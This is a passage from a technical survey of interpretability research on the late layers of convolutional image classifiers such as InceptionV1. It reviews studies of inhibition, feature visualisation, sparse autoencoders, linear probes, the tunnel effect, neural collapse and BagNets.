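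$$E^{+}=\sum_i \max\Big(0,\;h_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}\Big),\qquad E^{-}=\sum_i \max\Big(0,\;-h_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}\Big)$$

A tense image strongly excites and strongly inhibits a unit at the same time. Hamblin and colleagues then optimise one image for the excitation and another for the inhibition, so that a viewer can see what each contributes. For the curve detector in mixed3b, unit 379, some tense photographs contain a curve in the preferred orientation in one place and a curve that inhibits the unit in another.

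They also tested whether people can guess what inhibits a unit. They showed 48 participants six photographs that strongly activated a unit and asked them to pick, from nine others, the one that activated it most and the one that inhibited it most. Participants identified the activating photograph well in all three layers tested, but they identified the inhibiting one significantly better in the first layer than in mixed4a or mixed5a. In the first layer, the inhibiting image is often the activating one with its colours reversed, whereas in mixed5a the two seem unrelated. Late units therefore seem to have no visual opposite in the way that a dark-left edge has a dark-right edge.

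Superposition can produce the same signs, so late inhibition does not necessarily encode rules about which things exclude each other. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six separate inputs. With twelve hidden units, a network can do this exactly, and each input affects only its own output. With fewer hidden units, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the two effects largely cancelled. In another small network, which computed XOR exactly, inhibition was part of the rule, with an OR feature exciting the output and an AND feature inhibiting it. An observer could not distinguish the two cases from the totals *E*<sup>+</sup> and *E*<sup>−</sup> alone.

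In InceptionV1, much of the late inhibition seems to cancel interference between features. Hamblin and colleagues took 20 units from each layer and collected the photographs with the most excitation and inhibition combined. If each unit followed its own rule about what to exclude, these photographs should differ from unit to unit, and in early layers they mostly do. In deeper layers, the same photographs kept coming up, although the photographs that most activated each unit still differed almost entirely. Some photographs with a single clear subject, such as a dog's face or an emergency vehicle, were in the top 100 by this combined measure for at least 15 of the 20 units. It is more plausible that the network spreads the emergency-vehicle feature over many channels, and that negative weights cancel the resulting interference, than that 15 unrelated units all have a rule about emergency vehicles.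 Counting negative weights in late layers would therefore not measure how often the network rules things out.

### What people can predict from the images

If an optimised image shows what a unit detects, it should help people predict how the unit responds to new photographs. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this for units throughout InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine at the opposite extreme, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly. For some units, the reference images were optimised with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. For others, they were ordinary photographs, intended only as a baseline.

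Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a harder task in a second study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more, so they had to work out which part of the photograph mattered. This ought to favour optimised images, which are supposed to isolate the cause of an activation from things that merely accompany it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies. Guessing would give 50%.

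| Reference images | New photographs (Borowski and colleagues) | Covered photographs (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60 ± 3% |
| Optimised images | 82 ± 4% | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs | 92 ± 2% | 67 ± 3% |

The first study had ten participants in its main experiment, and the second had 50 online participants for each kind of reference image. Optimised images clearly helped in the first task, but photographs helped more, and participants answered about 3.7 seconds faster with them. The advantage of photographs held across most layers. In a follow-up with 23 people, the gap was larger, at 91% with photographs against 72% with optimised images. Experts did no better than lay participants. Results did not differ significantly between units picked at random and units picked for their clear visualisations, which is some reassurance that published examples are not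 unusually easy to interpret.

The second result is a bigger problem for the dispute about late layers, because both views depend on claims about which parts of an image a unit uses. Optimised images raised accuracy by only seven percentage points over no reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues also calculated that always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would score 63%. So a person who studies nine optimised images does only slightly better than one who assumes that units respond to objects.

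These results do not establish that the images are useless. Accuracy varied a lot between units, and participants did very well on a few of them. The patches had a fixed size and shape, so they could not always cover exactly the part that mattered. In the first study, the reference and test photographs both came from ImageNet, which might seem to give photographs an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that the point of explaining a unit is to understand how it behaves on natural images. This is reasonable, but the experiment measures how useful the images are to people, and an image could show a unit's preferences accurately without helping anyone make predictions.

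### Fooling circuits

An optimised image can also be wrong about a unit, however carefully people look at it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose unit *F* responds to feathers and unit *D* to doughnuts. A separate classifier *E* outputs 1 if the network's input is a photograph and 0 if it is an image from a feature visualisation. With a large constant *k*, the new units compute

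$$B=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE),\qquad C=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big),\qquad A=B+C$$

For a photograph, *E* is 1, so *B* is 0 and *A* equals *F*. During feature visualisation, *E* is 0, so *C* is 0 and *A* equals *D*. Unit *A* responds to feathers in photographs, but its optimised image shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole final layer, so that the optimised image for each class showed a different class. The network's top-1 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier *E* was right 99.49% of the time. With a small change, they could make a unit's optimised image show the Mona Lisa.

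Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact circuit, and Geirhos and colleagues present it mainly as a proof of concept. It is still instructive here because it follows an if-then rule, the kind of computation that the inference view predicts, and the optimised image shows no sign of this rule.

A second method needs no classifier and relies on the fact that optimised images usually activate units far more strongly than any photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues added units to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive for natural images but switch on at these unusually high activations. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, while the network's accuracy did not change. The same activation gap exists in unmodified networks, so an optimised image usually shows a unit operating outside its normal range.

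### Different routes to the same class score

To see whether this matters in an unmodified network, Geirhos and colleagues compared how InceptionV1 processes photographs and optimised images of the same class. If the optimised image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the preceding layers as a photograph of a cat. They ranked the activations in each layer by size and measured how well the rankings agreed. They then rescaled the agreement so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0.

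The score was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the optimised picture of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The score rose only in the last third, and Geirhos and colleagues warn that even there, similar activations may have come about in different ways.

This undermines one visual argument for the assembly view. An image optimised for a cat class may seem to show paws, ears and fur, but the middle layers that should detect such parts don't respond to it as they would to a real cat. The visible parts are therefore poor evidence that the network recognises real cats by assembling them. The inference view is less affected, because it depends mainly on which high-level features support the class, and the network's responses to optimised and real images become more similar near the top. The circuit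 evidence from weights and from photographs doesn't rely on this comparison.

The test used only pictures optimised for classes, so pictures optimised for hidden units such as 409 might do better or worse. The score could also be low even when the parts are similar, because an optimised image has unnatural colours and textures that should make it less similar to any photograph. A score of 0 therefore shows that the image is a bad guide to normal processing, but it doesn't show that the image shares no parts with a photograph of a cat.

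Geirhos and colleagues also prove that no improvement of the basic method can be reliable in general. They assume that a viewer knows a unit's highest and lowest values and the images that produce them. If the viewer guesses the midpoint for every other image, the guess is never off by more than half the range. No other way of using this information can guarantee a smaller error, even if the viewer knows that the unit belongs to a neural network, because for any unit there is another with the same two extreme images but very different responses to other images. This is a worst-case result, though, and the units in a trained network may be much more predictable. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

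### Sparse features in place of neurons

Some of the trouble comes from visualising individual neurons. If unit 55 of mixed4e stores pieces of several features, even a perfect picture of it will mix them together. Sparse autoencoders provide other directions to visualise. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found that sparse autoencoders could split some polysemantic neurons in the early layers into cleaner features. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applied them to layers mixed4a to mixed4e.

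Bozoukov's autoencoders learn 16 times as many features as the layer has channels, or 8,192 for mixed4b. At each position, the autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features and reconstructs the layer's activations from them. He looked mainly at features that the network computes largely in its 5×5 branches. In mixed4b, many of these respond to animals in a particular pose or position, such as facing left. Those in mixed4c are a mixture of pose features and general animal features, and those in mixed4d and mixed4e seem specific to certain kinds of animal.

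He also traced one circuit across three layers. In mixed4b, a feature for animals facing left and another for animals facing right both lead to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c. This is the same union over cases that Olah and colleagues found for dog heads, but these features don't depend on single neurons being easy to interpret. The face feature then leads to three features in mixed4d, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dogs' legs. The step from face to legs is hard to describe as assembly, since a face is not part of a leg. It could be an inference that legs are likely to be near a face.

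However, the method can't establish this. One of Bozoukov's ways of finding connections is to remove the whole activation at a position and see which activation in the next layer changes most. This also removes any fur, legs and background that the layer detects there, so if he found the link from face to legs this way, it could be just a side effect of removing those other features. Bozoukov's paper is short and mostly presents selected examples, so the sequence from poses to species is a promising observation but not yet a measured trend. He also found many of the optimised images in these layers too abstract to interpret without photographs beside them, so cleaner directions do not by themselves solve the problems of feature visualisation.

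Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers should test their interpretations of such features by manipulating the features. Sharma (2026) did this in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. He trained a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, to sort photographs of aircraft into 70 families, which it did with 92.2% accuracy. He then decomposed its last layer before average pooling into 8,192 sparse features.

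Several features seemed to correspond to parts, such as cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings, but the parts were specific to certain aircraft. One feature responded mainly to rear landing gear, and all 50 of its strongest activations came from Boeing 737s. Another responded to wings and the areas around engines, and all 50 of its strongest activations came from the Boeing 747 family. By this stage, a feature for a part may already carry much of the information about the class. These results fit the assembly view if the features detect very specific parts. They also fit the inference view if the network drew its conclusion in an earlier layer, or if the features combine a part with other signs of the aircraft's type. The features were also not limited to single parts, as the landing-gear feature sometimes responded to engines.

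Sharma chose eight features and tested each on the 50 positions in photographs that activated it most. In one experiment, he blurred the part of the photograph where the feature was active. In the other, he left the photograph unchanged and set the feature to zero.

| Intervention | Average fall in the correct class's logit | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring the feature's position and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
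| Blurring a random region of the same kind | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Setting the feature to zero everywhere | 0.098 | none |

The blurring shows that the features mark regions that matter to the classification. Yet removing a feature lowered the logit by only about a fiftieth as much as blurring its region, and never changed a label. If the network followed a strict rule that required one of these features, removing that feature should have changed some labels. The result fits a classifier that adds up many small pieces of evidence. It could also mean that the autoencoder splits one part, such as the landing gear, into several features, so the others remain when Sharma removes one. Sharma raises this possibility and suggests removing groups of related features together.

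## What measurements say about change with depth and about the final step

Most of the evidence so far comes from selected units, features or photographs. Measurements on whole layers avoid that selection and can help test whether the style of computation changes with depth, which only the inference view predicts. But most of these measurements show how well a layer's activations separate the classes, which is only indirect evidence of how the layer computes those activations.

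### Gradual progress towards the classes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained linear probes at several depths in ResNet-50 to predict the ImageNet class. ResNet-50 is a residual network, so each of its 16 blocks adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. The probes received the average of each channel over all positions, as InceptionV1's readout does. The table gives the share of new photographs that each probe misclassified.

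| Blocks | Channels | Error after the first of these blocks | Error after the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The error falls at every block except the eighth, where it rises by one point. Alain and Bengio found an almost equally steady improvement in Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, although each probe there used only 1,000 randomly chosen activations from layers that often had more than 200,000.

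This regularity is surprising, because training puts direct pressure only on the last layer to make the classes separable by a weighted sum. It may also seem odd that later layers are better at all, since no layer can add information about the photograph. If *X* is the photograph, *Y* one layer's activations and *Z* the next layer's, the data processing inequality states that

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

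where *I* measures how much one variable reveals about another. What improves with depth is the form of the information. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the same image file as a string of digits and letters. The printout contains at least as much information, but nobody would recognise the lion in time to run away.

The absence of a sudden jump slightly favours the assembly view. But layers that applied rules to wheels and windows could produce the same curve, since each rule would help with only a few of the 1,000 classes. The error also falls unevenly, to 76% over the first seven blocks and then to 31% over the remaining nine. The largest drop, ten points, comes at block 14, where the number of channels doubles, so the probe may do better partly because it has more inputs. This can't be the whole explanation, since the error rose slightly the previous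 time the channels doubled.

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, make a more precise claim about gradual change. They measure how badly a layer separates the classes by its "separation fuzziness",

$$D=\mathrm{Tr}\big(SS_w\,SS_b^{+}\big)$$

where *SS<sub>w</sub>* describes how much examples vary within their class, *SS<sub>b</sub>* describes how much the class averages differ, and the plus sign marks a generalised inverse. With a single activation, *D* is just the first kind of variance divided by the second. Suppose the activation averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and varies within each class with a variance of 4. The variance between the class averages is 1, so *D* is 4. If the next layer keeps the averages but reduces the variance within each class to 2, *D* falls to 2.

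According to the law, every layer reduces the fuzziness by about the same factor *ρ*, so that after *l* layers

$$D_l\approx\rho^{\,l}D_0$$

In one network with 20 layers, *ρ* was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers and about 2% of it was left after 19 layers. He and Su found correlations between depth and the logarithm of *D* ranging from −0.997 to −1.000 in nine networks with 4, 8 or 20 layers. This pattern developed gradually, as the lower layers improved faster early in training and the upper layers caught up later.

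If InceptionV1 followed this law, its late layers would make the same proportional progress as its early ones, which would be evidence against a change in the kind of work they do. But the nine networks were fully connected, not convolutional, and He and Su trained them on 1,000 images of clothing, each shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They also trained each network with several learning rates and reported the one that fitted the law best, so the correlations partly reflect that selection. Two convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG13, followed the law less closely. Residual networks followed it only when He and Su counted each block as one step, and the fit was weaker in ResNet18 than in shallower ones. The law did not hold at all without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training.

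Three other researchers reproduced He and Su's results. One of them, Cheng Shi, later helped to show how much the law depends on the training settings. In *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024) write of the law that "just as many networks do not abide by it". They varied how non-linear the network was by replacing the ReLU with max(*αx*, *x*), which is an ordinary ReLU when *α* is 0 and leaves its input unchanged when *α* is 1. They also varied the amount of noise in training, which they increased by corrupting the data and labels, raising the learning rate, using smaller batches or randomly switching off units.

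The later layers did most of the separating when non-linearity was strong and noise was low, while the earlier layers did most of it when non-linearity was weak and noise was high. Between these extremes, all layers contributed about equally, and the networks had their highest test accuracy on handwritten digits. Shi and colleagues compare a network to a row of blocks joined by springs and pulled from one end. Friction makes the springs farther from that end stretch less, and shaking the row evens out the stretching. They saw similar behaviour in convolutional networks, including a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes.

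These results make it risky to infer from a bend in the curve that the kind of computation changes. Late layers might contribute more than early ones because they perform inference over features, or because the learning rate was low. For the same reason, a straight line is weak evidence that all layers work the same way.

### Small steps in residual networks

The title of Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, sounds like direct support for the inference view, but "inference" there has nothing to do with logic. It refers to a series of small corrections that make the network's answer better. A residual block turns activations *h<sub>i</sub>* into

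$$h_{i+1}=h_i+F_i(h_i)$$

where *F<sub>i</sub>* is the block's own computation. Training minimises a loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. If the block makes only a small change, the new loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(h_{i+1})\approx\mathcal{L}(h_i)+F_i(h_i)\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i}$$

The block lowers the loss if the last term is negative, that is, if it moves the activations roughly in the direction that reduces the loss. Jastrzębski and colleagues call a series of such moves iterative inference.

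In the simplest case, where the readout comes directly after the block, the direction of steepest descent is

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h}=W_y-\sum_k p_k W_k$$

where *y* is the correct class, *W<sub>k</sub>* is the list of readout weights for class *k*, and *p<sub>k</sub>* is its current probability. Suppose a photograph shows a labrador, and the network gives labrador a probability of 0.5, golden retriever 0.4 and tabby cat 0.1. The direction is then 0.5 times the labrador weights, minus 0.4 times the golden retriever weights, minus 0.1 times the cat weights. A step this way strengthens the evidence for the labrador and weakens the evidence for its rivals, especially the closest one. This resembles the suppression of rival conclusions that the inference view predicts. But the block needs no rule about dogs to do it, only a tendency to push activations away from the border between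 two classes. It also never receives the correct label of a new photograph, so it can follow this direction only as far as the activations allow it to predict the label.

Jastrzębski and colleagues tested four residual networks on CIFAR-10, with between 10 and 54 blocks. In all four, the blocks moved activations in a direction that lowered the loss, and higher blocks did so more consistently. In the two networks with only one ordinary convolution before their blocks, the first block changed the activations by up to twice their original size, and removing it ruined the network's accuracy. Most of the higher blocks made small changes, and removing any one of them hardly affected accuracy.

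The contrast between early and late blocks was much milder in the other two networks, which also had convolutions between groups of blocks. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that these extra convolutions formed most of the new representations and the blocks refined them. In the deepest network, the last five blocks mainly corrected borderline cases, where changing a probability by less than 10% would change whether the label was right.

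This is some of the best evidence for a change with depth, from forming features to adjusting them. The change doesn't match either view well, because the later blocks don't seem to build larger parts or apply rules. It may also be specific to residual networks, because a block that adds to its input can easily leave most of it unchanged, whereas an inception module replaces its input.

In an online discussion of *Zoom In*, one commenter cited residual networks as an argument against the circuits programme. These networks can be very deep, and they seem to adjust the data continuously, which looks less like a decision tree that people could follow. This is a good reason not to expect a single layer where "wheel" and "window" become "car", but it is a weaker argument against circuits in general. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in a residual network too, and each block still contains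 weighted sums and ReLUs, which are enough to compute an AND. Several blocks could also compute a rule together, each contributing a small part, although that rule would be hard to read.

### Late layers that mostly compress

A third possibility is that late layers mainly discard differences that no longer matter. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Tunnel Effect* that large image classifiers divide into two parts. The first, the extractor, produces features from which a linear probe (a weighted sum of the features) can already identify the class. The second, the tunnel, compresses these features and adds little accuracy. They define the tunnel as starting at the first layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy.

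| Network | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | CINIC-10 (10 classes, more images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | layer 4 | not given | not given |
| VGG-19 | layer 7 | layer 8 | layer 7 |
| ResNet-34 | layer 20 | layer 29 | layer 17 |

Inside VGG-19's tunnel, the activations for photographs of the same class moved closer together and the class centres moved further apart. The number of dimensions in which the activations varied appreciably fell to about ten, the number of classes. In the fully connected networks, the extractor always ended at about the same layer, so extra layers only made the tunnel longer. Shorter VGG networks trained from scratch were about as accurate as the full network if they had at least as many layers as the full network's extractor.

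Masarczyk and colleagues also swapped tunnels between tasks. They trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving a copy after each task. Combining the first extractor with the second tunnel raised accuracy on the first task from 92.0% to 92.5%. Combining the second extractor with the first tunnel lowered accuracy on the second task from 93.9% to 93.7%. If the tunnel had contained rules about particular classes, replacing it with one adapted to different classes should have lowered accuracy substantially.

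There are two reasons for caution here. The second tunnel started from the first one's weights and changed little during training, so the two may have been interchangeable partly because they were nearly the same. Accuracy also dropped considerably when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's layers to their untrained weights, so the tunnel does something useful.

In a larger study, *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks and 8,604 linear probes and found that the effect depends heavily on the data. They defined the tunnel by how well a layer's features work on other datasets, such as photographs of flowers, birds or aircraft, since compression for one set of classes should discard details that matter for others. For each dataset, they divided the probe's accuracy just before the readout by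 its accuracy at the best layer. If the best layer gives 80% and the layer just before the readout gives 60%, the network retains 75%, which counts as a strong tunnel. Averaged over these datasets, 39 of the 64 networks had strong tunnels, 13 medium, 8 weak and 4 practically none.

Small images and few classes made tunnels stronger. When Harun and colleagues trained the same VGG-type network on images of different sizes, the tunnel covered layers 9 to 16 with 32 by 32 pixels but only layers 13 to 16 with 224 by 224. Spreading the same 10,000 training images over 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding images per class mattered less. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images also raised the average retained accuracy from 64% to 78%. Among eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet, they found a weak tunnel in the two versions of ResNet-50 and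 none in most of the others.

They repeated the swapping experiment with a ResNet-18 and 100 ImageNet classes, again with half of the classes in each task. The results were very different:

| Image size | Task | Own tunnel | Other task's tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | First 50 classes | 64.0% | 37.6% |
| 32×32 | Second 50 classes | 68.2% | 23.8% |
| 224×224 | First 50 classes | 74.4% | 54.3% |
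| 224×224 | Second 50 classes | 78.0% | 46.1% |

The late layers must therefore have learned something specific to their own classes. But accuracy stayed far above the 2% expected by chance, so some of what they learned transfers. These networks, too, learned the second task after the first, so some of the transfer may come from the shared starting point.

The probe results for ResNet-50 are consistent with this. Its last probe was right about 69% of the time, so an earlier probe would need about 66% accuracy to meet the original definition's 95% threshold. The probe after the fifteenth block reached only 61%, so the tunnel in this network could begin only at the last block. Neither group tested InceptionV1, but it was trained on 1,000 classes with images of 224 by 224 pixels, the conditions under which tunnels are weakest. It is therefore unlikely that everything from mixed4c onwards is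 only compression. Cheng and colleagues' earlier finding that later layers mainly remove redundant interactions came from handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, where compression is likely to be strongest.

Compression is also mostly compatible with the other two views, because it describes a result rather than the method that produces it. For example, the union of left-facing and right-facing dog heads compresses because it turns two different inputs into the same response. This leaves open the original question of whether the network does so by aligning templates or by something like a proof by cases. Compression is a separate explanation only where the layers treat all classes in the same way, as VGG-19's tunnel appeared to do.

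### Collapse at the last layer

The most extreme compression occurs just before the readout. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that were trained further after they classified every training example correctly. As training continues, the last layer's activations for all examples of a class shrink towards the class average, which is called neural collapse. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the class averages also spread as far apart as possible, and each class's readout weights line up with its average.

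The resulting arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame. Measured from their common centre, the averages of *K* classes all have the same length, and the cosine of the angle between any two is

$$\cos\theta=-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With three classes, the class vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. With 1,000 classes, the cosine between any two is about −0.001, so they are almost perpendicular, and the labrador class is no closer to the golden retriever class than to the sports car class.

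Full collapse would leave the readout very little to do. Let *h* be a photograph's activations and *μ<sub>k</sub>* the average of class *k*, both measured from the common centre. Then

$$\lVert h-\mu_k\rVert^2=\lVert h\rVert^2-2\,h\cdot\mu_k+\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every class. The last is too, because the averages have equal length. The class with the largest *h* · *μ<sub>k</sub>* is therefore the one whose average is nearest to *h*. If the readout weights point along these averages and the constants are equal, the readout selects the nearest class average. In that case the layers below have already determined the class, and the readout has no parts to assemble or separate pieces of evidence to combine. The log-odds formula would still describe the readout, but it would no longer explain how the network recognises a labrador.

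Real networks only approach this state. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that signs of collapse appear before the network reaches perfect training accuracy and then increase gradually, so collapse is a matter of degree. A bigger problem is that collapse on training examples may not extend to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) found that it did not in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The paper also describes several settings in which more collapse on the training set went with worse performance on new images or new tasks.

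New photographs of the same class therefore still differ at the last layer, and the readout has to classify them despite these differences. Experiments on training photographs could thus make the readout's task look simpler than it is.

### How simple the final step can be

If the layers below do most of the work, a much simpler readout might be enough. Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, fit sparse linear models to a trained network's last features, so that each class depends on only some of them. Their method uses an elastic net, which in its standard form minimises

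$$\text{loss}(W)+\lambda\Big(\alpha\sum_j|W_j|+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j W_j^2\Big)$$

The first penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero. The second tends to spread weight over features that carry the same information instead of picking one arbitrarily. A larger *λ* leaves fewer features per class but usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Wong, Santurkar and Madry also ran experiments with people on predicting what a model will do, detecting spurious correlations and understanding misclassifications.

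A sparse readout appeals to defenders of the inference view because it makes it easier to list the features the network uses as signs of a class. But the readout still only adds these features together, as the short formulas for CLIP do. The penalty also makes the list short, so the list's length doesn't show that the original readout relied on so few features.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, simplify the layers below the readout instead. Their BagNets are variants of ResNet-50 in which each feature can depend only on a small patch of the image. The network combines evidence from all the patches without regard to where they are. If *f<sub>p</sub>* is the list of features for patch *p* and there are *N* patches, the logit for class *k* is

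$$z_k=b_k+\frac1N\sum_{p=1}^{N}W_k\cdot f_p$$

Each patch adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever the other patches contain. A patch with a dog's nose supports "labrador retriever" just as much if the rest of the photograph is upside down or cut into pieces. InceptionV1's readout also averages over positions, but each position in mixed5b receives information from a large part of the photograph, so earlier layers can combine distant parts before the averaging.

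With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the area of a 224 by 224 image, a BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% on ImageNet. InceptionV1 reached 89.5%. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, a BagNet still did about as well as AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition.

This result is a problem for both views. If a car's windows and wheels don't fit in the same patch, a BagNet can't check that the windows are above the wheels, or even that both are present. Good accuracy therefore requires neither assembling whole objects nor applying strict logic to distant features. The network instead sums evidence from many patches, which counts as inference only in the looser sense. Within a patch, it can still assemble small parts or combine them by rules.

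The result shows that local patches are enough to do well on ImageNet, but ordinary networks may well combine distant parts too, even if this gains them only a few points of accuracy. Brendel and Bethge suggest that deep networks owe most of their advantage over older bag-of-features methods to better fine-tuning rather than to a different way of deciding. That is plausible for the accuracy, but InceptionV1 has late circuits with a clear spatial layout, such as the car detector, which suggest that its decisions don't come from local patches alone.

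In the conference poster *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) looked for the connections behind each of AlexNet's 1,000 class outputs instead of simplifying the whole network. For each class, they scored every connection by how much it contributed to that output and removed the lowest-scoring ones. They then measured how well the remaining circuit could stand in for the original output, which they call circuit substitution accuracy.

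The median class needed only 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned circuit's accuracy. Moderate pruning often improved accuracy. At the best point, the median circuit kept 13.3% of its connections and reached 188% of its unpruned accuracy. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network needs inhibition to settle conflicts between interfering pathways. If so, removing the competing pathways would make much of that inhibition unnecessary.

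This fits the earlier evidence from Hamblin and colleagues that much late inhibition cancels interference. It could also fit the inference view if the removed pathways carried evidence for rival classes. Checking which connections pruning removes could help distinguish the two explanations. If inhibition encodes rules, the pathways removed for "labrador retriever" should come mainly from similar classes such as "golden retriever". If it cancels interference, many should come from classes with no visible connection to dogs. The overlap between the circuits of different classes ranged from less than 1% to more than 99%, which gives plenty of variation for this test.

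## Convolutional networks trained to compare, plan or act

Naming the object in a photograph may take little reasoning. BagNets come close to InceptionV1's accuracy by adding up evidence from small patches, so if a classifier's late layers contain no logic, that could be because the task doesn't need any. Convolutional networks can also learn tasks that take more than recognising objects, such as judging whether two shapes match, dodging obstacles in a video game or planning a route. These networks are better places to look for inference over features.

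### Same or different

Suppose an image contains two shapes, each either a circle or a square. Let *a* be 1 if the left shape is a circle and 0 if it is a square, and let *b* be the same for the right shape. A network that detects sameness should output 1 when *a* and *b* are equal and 0 otherwise. The interaction between *a* and *b* is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. A weighted sum of *a* and *b* always has an interaction of zero, so it can't do this task.

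A network with ReLUs can do it in two very different ways. It can memorise the matching pairs, with one detector for two circles and another for two squares. For 100 shapes this takes 100 detectors, and none of them is any use for a 101st shape. Alternatively, it can compare the shapes feature by feature:

$$D=\sum_i |u_i-v_i|$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* and *v<sub>i</sub>* are the strengths of feature *i* in the two shapes. *D* is zero for any identical pair, even if the shape never appeared in training. Each absolute value needs only two ReLUs, as in complex Gabors. The useful test is therefore whether a trained network can handle new shapes.

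In early studies, convolutional networks struggled with same-different problems. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018) tested them on a standard set of 23 problems about visual relations and found the same-different ones hard. After a second, more controlled experiment, it concluded that the networks solve such problems "via rote memorization". *Not-so-CLEVR* (2018), by Kim, Ricci and Serre, likewise concluded that learning same-different relations strains feedforward networks, which pass information in one direction only. According to *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025), Puebla and Bowers found in 2022 that networks did well on problems similar to their training data but much worse on a substantially different family of problems with the same relation. Larger networks such as ResNets had the same weakness.

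Later work was more successful. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) took ResNets already trained on other images and trained them further on the same-different task. The networks then generalised to unseen objects of the same general kind. The 2025 paper also reports success, using meta-learning, which trains a network across many related tasks so that it learns new ones more easily. These results make it hard to maintain that convolutional networks can only memorise pairs. But they only describe the networks' behaviour, and don't show which layers make the comparison or how.

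The clearest contrast comes from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let each patch draw on information from any other patch at every layer. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) reports that vision transformers judge sameness in two stages, a perceptual one followed by a relational one. This is close to what we would expect of late layers if they perform inference over features.

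The same may not be true of convolutional networks. A convolution combines only nearby positions, so the network can't combine information about two distant shapes until several layers have passed or pooling has shrunk the grid. It might therefore compare shapes late only because they are far apart in the image. Distance doesn't limit a transformer in this way, so finding two stages in a transformer is more informative.

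### From objects to actions in CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin. For *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers to play the game from single images of 64 by 64 pixels. The network outputs a policy, which gives the probability of each action, and a value, which is roughly an estimate of the probability of reaching the coin.

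The third convolutional layer contains features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. Hilton and colleagues traced the influence of such features on the outputs with integrated gradients. This method raises all of a layer's activations together from zero to their actual values and records how much each one contributes to the change in an output *F*:

$$A_i=a_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

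The contributions add up to *F*(*a*) − *F*(0). Coins usually raise the value and enemies usually lower it. False detections change the value in the same way. When a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature, the value rose from 95% to 98% for one step. When the crouching player activated the buzzsaw feature, the value fell from 94% to 85%.

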